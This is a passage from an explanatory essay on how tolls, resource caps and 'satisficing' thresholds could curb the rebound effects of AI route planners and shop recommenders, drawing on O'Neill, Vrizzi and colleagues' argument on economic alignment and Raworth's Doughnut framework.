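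Road tolls can get drivers to divide themselves between routes in the best way when a navigation app can't. In the earlier motorway example, the motorway is 9 minutes faster than the alternative at the best split of traffic, so drivers have good reason to ignore an app that sends them the slower way. At that split, each additional car on the motorway delays the others by a total of 9 minutes. A toll worth 9 minutes, or $3 for drivers who value their time at $20 an hour, makes the two routes equally attractive. Every app that counts tolls when comparing routes would then give suitable advice, and drivers without an app would face the same incentive.

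The toll has to reflect conditions on other roads too. If the city charges for the motorway but not for village streets, some drivers will cut through the villages to save $3. A routing app can protect those streets without new toll equipment by changing how it weights roads, but this affects only the people who follow that app. Tolls are also harder on people who earn little and cannot change their working hours.

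### Caps and satisficing

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that changing individual systems is not enough while the economy around them aims for endless growth. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They expect an economy that pursues growth to use efficiency gains to produce more, so they propose caps on energy and material use alongside taxes on environmental damage.

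A cap deals with the rebound directly. If a country limits the total fuel that delivery companies can burn, a better route planner may lead to more parcels but not to more fuel use. Regulators only have to measure the total, not work out how much of it the planner caused. A tax, by contrast, sets the price of pollution but leaves the amount uncertain.

Caps also have drawbacks. If demand grows faster than expected, the price of staying under the cap can rise sharply. A national cap does not cover factories abroad that make imported goods. While a cap is binding, other efforts to reduce the same emissions may achieve nothing extra. For example, if companies can trade allowances, a shop whose re-ranker saves 1,000 tonnes frees up allowances for someone else to use, so the saving reduces total emissions only if the government then lowers the cap.

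O'Neill and colleagues suggest two caps specifically for AI: limits on data centres' energy use and "compute budgets". These would restrict the footprint of the computing, which is the smallest part of the problem for a route planner or a shop's recommender. Limiting the physical effects of these systems would require caps on quantities such as fuel, raw materials or total emissions.

O'Neill and colleagues also want AI systems to satisfice instead of optimize, which means meeting several separate thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. Success on one threshold cannot compensate for failure on another. The thresholds would come from the "Doughnut", economist Kate Raworth's framework, which sets a minimum for meeting people's needs and a maximum for pressure on the environment.

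A shop might apply this by having its recommender accept any list with at least 95% of the best achievable relevance, an expected return rate under 10% and a total expected footprint below a set amount. The shop would not need to choose a value of λ, which means deciding how many kilograms of carbon a point of relevance is worth. Errors in the data would also matter less. A re-ranker that always picks the lowest estimate tends to select the largest underestimates, and accepting everything under a generous limit reduces this effect.

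Choosing the thresholds can be as contentious as choosing λ. A system that stops reducing returns at 10% will not reach 5%, even if doing so would cost almost nothing. Thresholds for each list do not limit the number of lists, so a shop could meet all of them and still sell more every year. A company that satisfices may also lose customers to one that does not, so O'Neill and colleagues also call for changes in ownership and business goals.

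They argue from economics and earlier research, and did not test a satisficing recommender. A shop could test one by randomly assigning customers to its usual recommender, a re-ranker with a penalty, or a version with thresholds. It would then compare the total footprint of what each group bought and kept, using life cycle assessments that were not part of the ranking.
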